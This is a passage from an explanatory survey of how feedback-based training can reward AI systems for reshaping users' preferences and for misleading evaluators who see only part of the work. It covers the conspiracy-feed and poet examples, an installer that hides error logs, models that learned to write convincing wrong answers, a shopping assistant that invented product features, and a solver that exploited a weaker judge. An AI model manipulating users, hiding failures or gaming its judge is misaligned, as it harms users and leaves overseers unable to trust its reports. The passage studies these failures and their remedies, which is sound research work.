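- A, the actions open to the system
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a leads from state s and evaluation θ to state s′ and evaluation θ′
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the reward that a person with evaluation θ assigns to that step

The system's action now affects the user's preferences, θ, as well as the world. The same step can have a different rating for each θ, and the model doesn't specify which rating the system should maximise. Treating θ as part of the state doesn't settle this, because an ordinary decision process still needs a single reward function. The obvious candidate rates each step by the user's evaluation at that moment, but it is one of several.

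### Bob and the conspiracy feed

In the main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural views. His ratings of each action depend on which Bob gives them:

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
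| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system's reward at each step is the rating Bob gives at that step. Carroll and colleagues call this objective real-time reward:

return = R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_θ_{H−1}(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H)

Here H is the horizon. Natural Bob rates the first conspiracy post at −100, but converted Bob rates every later one at 100. The two simplest policies therefore earn:

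always influence: −100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

always do nothing: 10H

| Horizon | Always influence | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | −100 | 10 |
| 2 steps | 0 | 20 |
| 3 steps | 100 | 30 |
| 10 steps | 800 | 100 |

Converting Bob earns more when 100(H − 2) exceeds 10H, which is true for any horizon of three steps or more. Mixing the two actions doesn't help at three steps, because a system that waits one step before converting Bob earns 10 instead of 100. If the interaction never ended and the system discounted later rewards, converting Bob would be best for any discount factor above 0.55.

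Natural Bob and converted Bob each evaluate the whole period, including the steps when the other is present, and they disagree. Natural Bob would never want the system to show him conspiracy theories, even if he came to believe them, while converted Bob would always want it to, even if he stopped believing them. No policy is best by both evaluations, which Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity.

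A defender of real-time reward could reply that if the ratings are right, the system should convert Bob, because he ends up much more satisfied. Carroll and colleagues answer that this relies on two contested assumptions, that a person's welfare is the sum of their welfare at each moment and that the two Bobs rate things on the same scale. The defender could also say that if natural Bob hated the prospect of conversion, he would rate the first step low enough to outweigh all the later ratings. But converted Bob could raise his own ratings in response, and each would keep adjusting his ratings to outweigh the other's, without end.

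A second example makes real-time reward harder to defend. A person originally rates the system's inaction 5 and its influence 0. Once influenced, the person rates them 25 and 20. Both versions of the person prefer inaction by 5 points. But over ten steps, constant inaction earns 50, while nine steps of influence followed by one of inaction earn 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. The system gains by turning the person into someone who rates both actions higher, although neither version of the person wants it to.

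A conversation with an AI system can shift how real people rate their options, though people don't change their whole outlook in one step. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) reports an experiment in which people who talked to manipulative AI agents lowered their ratings of the best options and raised their ratings of harmful ones. This result supports the assumption that systems can change people's evaluations. It doesn't support the claim that reward would teach a system to do so, because the agents were manipulative by design.

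### How the horizon changes the incentive

To say that a system has influenced someone, we need to know how that person would have changed without it. Carroll and colleagues take as their baseline a policy π_noop that always does nothing. The probabilities of the different sequences of evaluations under this policy are the person's natural evolution. An objective creates an incentive for reward influence if every policy π* that is optimal for it changes those probabilities:

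P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π*) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop)

This definition is broader than the instrumental control incentive in the graphical test, because it includes changes the system causes by accident. Suppose a system is rewarded for acting as randomly as possible, and its random actions happen to change people. Under this definition, it has an incentive for reward influence, even though the changes don't increase its reward.

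Carroll and colleagues then prove that, under certain conditions, a long enough horizon always creates such an incentive. Their theorem covers finite processes without chance events, in which the person has only two possible evaluations and can never return to the first after leaving it. Let r_after be the long-run average reward per step that some policy achieves once it has influenced the person, and r_before the best long-run average without influence. Each is the limit of total real-time reward divided by the number of steps. The theorem states that if

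r_after − r_before > ε

for some positive ε, then every optimal policy influences the person when H is large enough.

The proof depends on the system needing only a fixed number of steps, k, to change the person. However badly those steps go, their contribution to the average shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows. A policy that uses k steps to change the person and then acts well therefore has the same long-run average as if the person had been in the new state from the start. Its lead over any policy without influence eventually exceeds εH, which is positive. Since the process is finite, a single horizon is long enough for it to beat all of those policies.

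If rewards are constant after the change, and the k steps of influence lose C in total, influence pays when

H > (C + k × r_after) / (r_after − r_before)

For Bob this gives (100 + 100) / 90, or about 2.2, as before. His case falls just outside the theorem, because he recovers when the system stops. A stronger initial objection delays the incentive but doesn't remove it. If natural Bob rated the first post at −10,000 instead of −100, conversion would still yield more reward from 113 steps onwards.

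The theorem does not imply that the influence is harmful, since a tutor that taught a pupil to enjoy mathematics could meet the same condition. The theorem also covers only which policy is optimal, not whether training would find it.

Researchers had disagreed about whether short or long horizons are safer. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by separating three effects of a longer horizon. It makes more kinds of influence possible, since an agent that looks ahead fewer than N steps cannot learn a plan that needs N. It gives the agent more time to recover any reward it gave up to exert influence. It also makes the agent account for later harm, if that harm eventually lowers the reward.

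One example combines all three. A system that does nothing receives a reward of 1 per step. A system that influences the person receives −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on. The system chooses one course at the start and keeps to it.

| Horizon | Influence | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 4 | 5 |
| 6 steps | 10 | 6 |
| 15 steps | 19 | 15 |
| 16 steps | 15 | 16 |

With a horizon of one step, the system cannot change the person. With two to five steps it can, but doing so isn't optimal. Influence is optimal from six to fifteen steps, and stops being optimal at sixteen because the person's ratings have fallen so far.

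A short planning horizon can create the incentive, as with clickbait. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system earns a reward of 10 for showing a trusting reader clickbait and 6 for showing them solid news. Once the reader has seen clickbait, they lose trust, and the rewards fall to 1 for clickbait and 2 for news. A system that considers only one step shows clickbait. Over three steps, showing only news earns 18, while clickbait followed by news earns 14. The best three-step plan is to show news twice and then clickbait, which earns 22 because the loss of trust falls outside the horizon. A system that considers at least two steps but makes a new plan at every step keeps showing news, because it never reaches the end of its plan.

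According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Longer horizons could also let a recommender discover ways to addict its users. Methods that shorten the horizon in training can remove the incentive to addict users but leave the incentive to show clickbait.

### Whose evaluation should count

If no horizon is safe, designers could change which of the person's evaluations the system tries to satisfy. The simplest way is to score everything by the initial evaluation, θ₀, so that the system gains nothing by making the person's later evaluations more favourable. The frozen model of a user's tastes in the recommender example works similarly. It protects natural Bob, who never sees a conspiracy post because he rates every one −100.

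The method fails for Derek, whose case Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he is a poet he hates it, and rates each step at −10. An assistant that maximises his initial evaluation gets him to become a poet and remain one, because he would have rated that life highly before he started it. The assistant gains nothing from the change in his preferences, but it cannot make him a poet without causing it. It doesn't count his later ratings, so it would do the same if he rated each step at −1,000.

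Scoring by the initial evaluation can also give the system an incentive to keep a person's preferences from changing. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the designers learn his preferences, the system keeps him one, and if he recovers by chance, it converts him again. Asking him again from time to time may not help, because once converted, he will ask to stay that way.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table gives the best policy under each for Bob starting with his natural views, Derek starting with his ambition, and a reader who starts out trusting. Bob's horizon is at least three steps.

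| Objective | Evaluation that counts | Bob | Derek | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The one held at each step | Convert | Leave alone | News until the last step |
| Final reward | The one held at the end | Convert | Push into poetry, then stop at the last step | News |
| Initial reward | The one held at the start | Leave alone | Push into poetry | Clickbait |
| Natural shifts reward | The ones the person would have had without the system | Leave alone | Push into poetry | Clickbait |
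| Constrained real-time reward | The one held at each step, but the system may not alter its natural evolution | Leave alone | Leave alone | News |
| Myopic reward | The current one, for the current step only | Leave alone | Push into poetry | Clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One that the designers choose as correct | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | All of them, each with a veto | Leave alone | Leave alone | News |

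Final reward is intuitively appealing because people often judge an experience better in hindsight. But it also lets converted Bob rate the step that converted him. Even with a horizon of one step, conversion then earns 100, while doing nothing earns 10. In Derek's case, the system makes him a poet for most of the period and stops at the end, so that he gives the final rating after he has left poetry and longs for it again. Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF for language models resembles final reward in one respect, since people judge a response after it has affected them.

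Privileged reward would work if the designers knew which evaluation was correct and could express it fully. Choosing one is a moral decision, however, and maximising it can still lead the person away from it, as happens when the designers choose the ambitious Derek's. The two objectives that do well in all three cases, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD, do so by recommending inaction. (For the reader, Carroll and colleagues count news as the system's default.)

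Better data about people would not remove these failures, because the comparison already assumes that the system knows every evaluation a person could have and how each action would change it.

### Influence that people want

Inaction is a poor ideal for a product meant to change people, such as a mathematics tutor or a therapy chatbot. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with Diana, who is tired and scrolling through bad news on the sofa. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. While tired, she rates the nudge −100 and inaction 10. Once energised, she rates the nudge 100 and inaction −100.

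These numbers are identical to Bob's. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but not want the feed to convert Bob, and no formula that uses only these numbers can distinguish the two cases. Carroll and colleagues concede that the problem is partly one of missing information, since a fuller description might separate the cases, but they doubt that designers could collect everything relevant in practice.

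Philosophers have faced a similar question about nudges by governments and companies. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if it makes people better off by their own judgment afterwards. Bob's conversion would pass that test. Richard Pettigrew objected in 2022 that a manipulative nudge can produce its own approval, and suggested requiring that people endorse the nudge both before and after it.

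Carroll and colleagues extend Pettigrew's condition to policies with many steps. They call a policy π unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ

where EU_θ is the expected total reward when evaluation θ rates the whole period. In other words, every version of the person must think the policy at least as good as doing nothing. The system then picks a policy that is Pareto efficient among these, meaning that no other acceptable policy is better by one evaluation without being worse by another. This is the ParetoUD objective in the table.

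The rule permits some influence. In one example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an AI system can persuade Taylor to do either. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is best, but both of them, and the undecided Taylor, think that staying stuck is worst. The rule therefore allows the system to encourage either one.

The system is not allowed to nudge Diana, because she objects when tired. People who may never exist also have a veto, since Θ includes every evaluation the system could produce. For example, a conspiracy theorist whom the system never creates could block an action that would help the real Bob. The more ways a system can change someone, the more potential objectors there are and the fewer actions it is allowed to take. Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction will often be the only permissible policy, and suggest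 that designers should then ask whether to build the system at all.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reject this as too conservative. They regard influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable, and want to limit it without requiring every possible self to agree. Their version of the model tracks the person's beliefs separately from their preferences and permits only policies that meet certain constraints. One of these, bounded influence, compares the person's expected preferences under the system's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀:

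gap(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t])

Here d measures distance. The gap must stay below a limit at every step, and the sum of the gaps must stay within a total budget, so a slow change can break the rule as well as a sudden one. A second constraint, epistemic integrity, forbids the system to increase factual error in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. A third, reflective endorsement, requires that the person, looking back from the end, not strongly regret the whole course of events.

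These constraints give different results in the earlier cases. Bounded influence treats Bob and Diana alike if their preferences move equally far. Epistemic integrity separates them, because the feed gives Bob false beliefs and the trainer need not give Diana any. Derek has no false beliefs either, but reflective endorsement protects him because, as an unhappy poet, he would regret what the system had done. It would not protect Bob, who is glad of the change once he is converted. A system could also evade it by letting Derek leave poetry just before the final judgement. Kanwal and Tran mention that designers could require endorsement over a period of time instead, which would make this harder.

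Anyone applying the proposal must decide what counts as a factual error, how to measure distance between preferences, how large the limits should be and which baseline to use. Kanwal and Tran offer their model as a sketch and leave these choices open. They suggest that for education the baseline might be a human tutor instead of no intervention. They also point out that a baseline of no intervention suits cases of manipulation but not addiction, where leaving someone's preferences alone may preserve the harm.

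Preferences can also change for good reasons or fluctuate at random. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes in people's moral judgements, which an AI system should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. If someone has thought harder about a question, the system could give their later answers more weight. If their answers fluctuate at random, it should use a method that tolerates noise. A designer therefore needs to know why a person's answers changed, but the answers alone may not show this.

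People also have views about whether AI should influence them at all. In the survey *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that actively advances a position and tries to influence its users. Some wanted to make their own decisions, and others worried about bias. The dynamic-reward model can represent such views only indirectly, through the ratings people give to the system's actions. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a better model would let people rate the change from one evaluation to another.

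Some evidence suggests that the timing of a rating matters in real use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for those that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand had severe potential to distort beliefs about reality. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more approval than average.

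Some users had adopted conspiracy theories that the chatbot endorsed, and had acted on them. Others had sent personal messages that it wrote for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues note that the higher approval could reflect a real wish to defer to the chatbot, and their data do not show that pursuing approval caused these conversations. If the developers collected ratings later, users who regretted sending a message could express that regret, but users who still believed a conspiracy theory might continue to approve.

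## Evaluators who see only part of the work

An evaluator whose preferences never change can still reward an agent for misleading them if they see only part of what it did. People who rate a chatbot's answer usually don't see the web pages it read, and those who rate a programming assistant see little of what it ran in the background. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what RLHF teaches an agent under these conditions.

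### An installer that can hide its errors

In the main example, an agent sets up software on a user's computer. It first installs the drivers for a graphics card. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running calculations on the card, but the installation may fail. The evaluator sees only a log file. If the agent runs the CUDA command normally, any error appears in the log. The agent can also add an instruction that discards error messages, though a successful installation still appears in the log.

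| What happens after the drivers | What the log contains | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Agent stops | Drivers installed | 1 |
| CUDA succeeds, with or without the added instruction | Drivers and CUDA installed | 11 |
| CUDA fails openly | Drivers installed, then an error | −4 |
| CUDA fails and the agent hides the error | Drivers installed | −5 |

The evaluator dislikes a hidden failure slightly more than an open one, here by 1.

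An agent that stops and an agent that hides a failure leave identical logs, so an evaluator who sees only the driver message has to guess which of the two happened. The evaluator's belief is the probability they give to each course of events that could have produced what they saw. Write p for the probability they give to a hidden failure. On average, they then expect this clean log to be worth

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−5) = 1 − 6p

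A failure in plain view is worth −4. When the installation fails, hiding the error therefore earns a better rating if 1 − 6p is greater than −4, which means

p < 5/6

Even a suspicious evaluator can leave the agent with an incentive to hide failures. An evaluator who is 80% sure that a clean log conceals a failure still rates it −3.8, slightly better than an open failure. The incentive disappears only if the evaluator is more than 83% sure. If hidden failures are worse than open ones by r instead of 1, the threshold becomes 5/(5 + r), which is 50% when r is 5 and 20% when r is 20. The chance that the installation succeeds doesn't affect the threshold, because the two ways of running the command differ only when it fails.

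Suppose the installation succeeds half the time and the evaluator assigns a 50% probability to a hidden failure. The three policies then compare as follows.

| Policy | True expected return | Expected return as it looks to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA openly | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and discard errors | 3 | 4.5 |

The open attempt would serve the evaluator best, but RLHF teaches the agent to discard errors. Lang and colleagues confirmed this by training reward models on a simulated evaluator's choices. The learned behaviour switched from hiding errors to logging them openly exactly where the formula predicts.

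### How the work looks to the evaluator

In the simplest form of RLHF, an evaluator compares two attempts at a task and picks the better one. Lang and colleagues assume that the evaluator picks the attempt with the higher expected return more often, and more reliably the larger the difference. They regard this as optimistic, since real people make other mistakes as well. The reward model, however, treats the evaluator as someone who saw everything. Given unlimited comparisons, it therefore learns the apparent return:

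G_obs(s) = the average of G(s′) over every sequence of events s′ that the evaluator thinks may have happened

Here s is what really happened and G is the true return. The evaluator's mistake about a single attempt can go in either direction:

overestimation error E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

underestimation error E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

When p is 50%, the evaluator values a clean log at −2. If the log hides a failure, the true return is −5 and the evaluator overestimates by 3. If the agent merely stopped, the true return is 1 and the evaluator underestimates by 3. Averaging over everything that might happen under a policy gives its true expected return J, its average errors Ē⁺ and Ē⁻, and its apparent expected return J_obs, which training maximises.

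### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

An agent can look better by making the evaluator overestimate its work more or underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues define a failure of each kind by comparing the agent's policy with one that has the highest true return.

A policy shows deceptive inflation if Ē⁺, the average overestimation error, and J_obs are both higher than under that best policy. This means the evaluator overestimates more and the agent gains from it. The installer that discards errors fits this definition, because its Ē⁺ is 1.5 and the open attempt's is 0.

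A policy shows overjustification if Ē⁻ and J are both lower than under the best policy. The agent has done worse work in order to keep the evaluator better informed. In the AXRP podcast episode *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, one of the paper's co-authors explains both failures with the example of a child whose parents have told him to clean the house. The child commits deceptive inflation if he sweeps dirt under the couch, and overjustification if he carries the broom through the living room on every trip so that his parents, who are trying to watch television, can see him working.

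Suspicious evaluators can cause overjustification. Suppose the CUDA installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after the drivers, and suppose an evaluator who sees a clean log is 90% sure that the agent hid a failure. Stopping is worth 1, but the evaluator values it at −4.4. Attempting the installation and leaving any errors visible is worth −2.5, and the evaluator values it correctly. The agent therefore attempts an installation that will probably fail, since a visible error shows that it hid nothing. No level of suspicion fixes this case, because when the evaluator is more trusting than the threshold, the agent attempts the installation and discards the errors.

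In a second example, the agent installs Python and may then add NumPy, a package for numerical work. This time a successful installation leaves no message unless the agent asks for a long, detailed log, which the evaluator dislikes reading. Suppose that NumPy adds 5 to the return, a failure and the long log each subtract 1, and installation succeeds half the time. The agent should install NumPy without the long log, but it never learns to do this, however trusting or suspicious the evaluator is. If the evaluator thinks there is more than a 30% chance that a silent log means success, the agent does better by skipping NumPy and letting them assume it is there. Below 30%, it installs NumPy with the long log.

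### Why one of the two must appear

The central theorem covers deterministic observations, where a given state of the world always looks the same to the evaluator. Let π_obs be a policy that maximises apparent return, and π* a policy that maximises true return. If neither policy maximises both, then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*.

The proof is short. For a single attempt, the overestimation error minus the underestimation error is always the apparent return minus the true return. The same holds for averages:

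Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π)

By assumption, π_obs looks better than π* but is worse, so the right-hand side is larger for π_obs. The left-hand side must then be larger too, which requires a higher Ē⁺ or a lower Ē⁻. If Ē⁺ is higher, π_obs shows deceptive inflation, since it also looks better. If Ē⁻ is lower, π_obs shows overjustification, since it is also worse.

The theorem classifies failures but doesn't predict how often they happen. It assumes that the apparent and true best policies differ, and that training finds the policy with the highest apparent return. Misleading policies and bad policies are also not the same. Lang and colleagues give small examples in which the best policy looks better than it is, and others in which a poor policy looks worse than it is.

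The definitions don't depend on what the agent knows or intends. Emmons explains on the podcast that the team wanted them to cover an agent that learns by trial and error to leave people with false beliefs. This choice has odd consequences. If the truly best policy happens to teach the evaluator a great deal, an agent that teaches them less could count as deceptive, because it leaves them with larger overestimates. Emmons says the team considered letting users of the definition choose another policy for comparison, but decided that this gave them too much freedom to change its meaning.

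### When the problem disappears

If the evaluator sees everything, the apparent return is the true return. The evaluator's comparisons then reveal the return of every attempt up to a constant, and the constant doesn't affect which policy is best.

The problem also disappears if the evaluator knows the agent's policy and reasons correctly about it. Someone who knew that the installer always discards errors would read every clean log as a failure. They would then rate the policy at 3, its true value, and prefer the open attempt at 3.5. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. An evaluator who knew that much could rate the agent without looking at its work, and their beliefs would have to change each time training changed the policy. People can do part of this, as when customers discount an advertisement's promises.

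An evaluator can't always fix the problem by choosing their ratings strategically. Suppose an agent can choose between A, B and C. C is the best option, but it looks identical to B to the evaluator, and an attempt at C occasionally produces A instead. If the evaluator rates what they see from B and C above A, the agent picks B, because B gets that higher rating every time. If they rate A higher, the agent picks A, so no way of rating what they see leads the agent to pick C.

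### Modelling what the evaluator believes

If designers know the evaluator's belief, they can build it into training. They then fit the reward model to true returns that would explain the evaluator's choices, given what the evaluator saw and what they believed about it.

Even with a perfect model of the evaluator's belief, their choices can be insufficient to determine the return. Lang and colleagues prove that the choices determine it only up to a constant and what they call the ambiguity, which is the set of changes to the return that some reward function could produce and that average to zero under the evaluator's belief, whatever they observe. In the installer example, a successful CUDA installation looks the same whether or not the agent was discarding errors. If the evaluator thinks the two cases equally likely, adding 100 to the return of one and subtracting 100 from the other would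 not change any of their choices. Training on a reward model with that mistake could lead the agent to discard errors.

Lang and colleagues compared ordinary RLHF with a version that knew the belief of a simulated evaluator.

| Case | Best policy | Ordinary RLHF learns | RLHF that models the belief learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% success, 50% suspicion | Install openly | Discard errors | Discard errors |
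| CUDA, 10% success, 90% suspicion | Stop | Install openly | Stop |
| NumPy, 50% success, 90% trust in a silent log | Install, short log | Skip NumPy | Install, short log |
| NumPy, 50% success, 10% trust in a silent log | Install, short log | Install, long log | Install, short log |

The belief-aware version found the best policy in three of the four cases, while ordinary RLHF found it in none. Lang and colleagues attribute the CUDA success to luck, because the ambiguity remains in that case too. The NumPy example has no ambiguity, and they prove that in such cases small errors in the assumed belief cause only small errors in the learned return.

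Real evaluators are harder to model because their beliefs differ and nobody has a belief about the complete state of a computer. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what people expect about the few features that matter to them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops such models and proposes a way to use them in practice. Designers could also have some of the work fully inspected, or let the evaluator question the agent about what it did. Questioning helps only if the agent reports what it knows, and Lang and colleagues describe getting it to do so as an unsolved problem.

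### A study with human evaluators

The installer's evaluator was a formula, but Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes language models better at misleading real people. They used two 7-billion-parameter models, which are small and weak by current standards.

Wen and colleagues trained one model to answer questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). It chose between two answers and argued for its choice. They trained it against two reward models, one built from people's judgements of such arguments and the other from general preferences between chatbot answers. The second model wrote Python programs. It received a reward of 1 for passing the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise, because people in a pilot study had checked such programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The full set had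 34 tests on average.

Wen and colleagues then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program in Python. The readers had three minutes to judge an answer with the passage in front of them, and the students had ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task | Rise in approval after RLHF | Share of all verdicts that were wrong | Share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
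|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the models' answers and programs were correct only slightly more often than before. The last column, the false positive rate, covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the difficulty of the problems it got wrong doesn't explain the rise.

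The evaluators put in at least as much effort after RLHF as before. The readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the students spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds compared with 540) and ran slightly more tests. Before RLHF, the question-answering model often contradicted itself or invented irrelevant evidence when it defended a wrong answer. Afterwards its arguments were consistent and its invented quotations and statistics were convincing. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read, and its faulty programs often passed every test the students thought of. In one case, an evaluator accepted a program that passed only 27% of the full tests, while one written before RLHF that passed 58% failed the evaluator's first test.

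Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Their method worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on their own model. When they trained with a reward for actual correctness, accuracy improved and the model misled people far less often. They concluded that misleading behaviour could emerge from standard training without anyone intending it.

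### What the reanalysis found

The claim that the training process was standard has not held up. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found what they consider major bugs. In the question-answering task, the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens before giving it to the model. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it classified 86–88% of the shortened ones as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The reward models didn't receive the passage at all.

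In most cases, then, the model being trained couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't have identified it, so training could only reward sounding convincing. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained models answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then repaired the experiment for the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, along with the reward, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

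The reanalysis also has gaps. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the study with human evaluators, and they retrained the model in only one of the three settings. In the programming task, they found that the original code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code, but they didn't rerun the experiment. They also attribute the misleading behaviour entirely to the missing text, but one of their own tests doesn't fit this explanation. When they shortened the passages again but kept the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The new model or prompts must therefore explain part of the difference.

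Wen's team replied that they had deliberately limited the information, because real evaluators don't have time to check long articles either. That is true of many evaluators, but the paper didn't mention that the reward models never saw the passages, and a short time limit doesn't explain why the model being trained should also lack the text.

The human results still show that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, but in a setting where neither the agent nor its judge had the information to get the task right. In the invented example of the summary writer, deception was most rewarding on the tasks the agent did worst, and here the code had made honest success almost a matter of luck. Once the model could read the passage and the judge could check it, honest answers received more reward and the model learned to give them. The study supports the conditional claim about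 reward-maximising agents, but it is poor evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that this experiment measures how often standard training leads models to act on it.

### Ratings given before the outcome is known

A customer who asks a shopping assistant for advice can't tell whether the advice was good until the product arrives. A rating given at the end of the chat therefore depends on the customer's prediction, which the assistant can influence to get a higher rating. A booking assistant has the same incentive if its user rates it before learning whether the booking went through.

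*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with assistants that could see a table of product features hidden from the customer. A larger language model played the customers and rated the assistants. Each customer also received an outcome score: 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product that lacked a required feature, and up to 1, depending on the price, for buying one that had it. During ordinary RLHF, satisfaction rose steadily while the outcome score fell below zero. One trained assistant told a customer who needed an 8K screen that two of the televisions had one, though none did.

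Liang and colleagues then simulated the purchase and showed the evaluator its outcome before asking for a rating. Satisfaction and the customers' actual benefit now rose together. The assistant's claims could still change what a customer expected, but not what the simulation showed about the product. Participants in an online study also did better and were more satisfied with the assistants trained this way.

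*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a marketplace test. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top rating, and the model used more of all four kinds of misleading language the study measured: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). In both studies, the assistant had the facts its evaluator lacked, so the results can't be explained by the model not knowing the right answer.

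### Judges weaker than the model they judge

An evaluator can also see all of the work and still not understand it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition-style mathematics problems. Its reward was the approval of a smaller AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which read each full written solution but had no answer key. The model was slightly worse than the judge at solving such problems at first, but soon became better. Its reward then kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The model could have earned approval by solving the problems correctly, but training still led it to make errors that the judge would accept.

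The remedy tested was a critic that argues against each solution before the judge decides. The same model acted as both solver and critic, and the critic's reward was higher when the solver's was lower. With the critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the solver's accuracy held near its peak instead of declining. Peak accuracy rose only from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for a model trained with an answer key. The stability matters more in practice, because developers who lack an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

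The critic also has an incentive to mislead the judge. In early runs, the judge favoured longer critiques, so the critic wrote longer and longer ones until it won almost every case. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by penalising critiques that exceeded a limit of at most 150 words, but the limit also prevents a critic from explaining a complicated error properly. They think critics trained without such restrictions will probably learn to exploit the judge by default.

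Whether a critic helps also depends on how the judge uses it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairings of a stronger model and a weaker judge on programming and logic puzzles, without any training. In three pairings, adding a critic cut by 7.3 to 10 percentage points the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted. In the other two it made no difference. The critic helped where it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its objections. Where it didn't help, the judges checked less after seeing a critique and treated the objections as claims to summarise. A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

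### Whether help works for people

The results for human evaluators are less consistent. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged questions with various kinds of help from a model, which gave no overall advantage. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people who read a debate between two AI systems judged contested claims correctly 70.1% of the time, while AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were correct 78.5% of the time.

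The most recent large experiment, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), used a much stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5. The 507 participants chose between a true and a false statement about little-known scientific and technological developments, read an exchange involving the model, and chose again. When two copies of the model argued for opposite statements, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single copy acted as an adviser, arguing for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no better than chance.

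Like a model in ordinary RLHF, the adviser makes its case with no opponent, to someone who can't check it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews earlier experiments with the same pattern and notes that human judges often went wrong because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent can point out what an adviser left out. But even after a debate, the people in Carro and colleagues' experiment were wrong more than four times in ten, and nobody had trained the debaters to exploit them, as RLHF might.

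Panels of people did better, and a weighted group vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Adding judges didn't significantly help panels of AI judges. Among individual AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this may be due to chance. When panels of similar AI judges discussed the question, a lone judge with the right answer abandoned it more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it, even when the judge with the right answer had started out more confident. The opposite happened in panels of different models.

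## Chatbots trained on their users' approval

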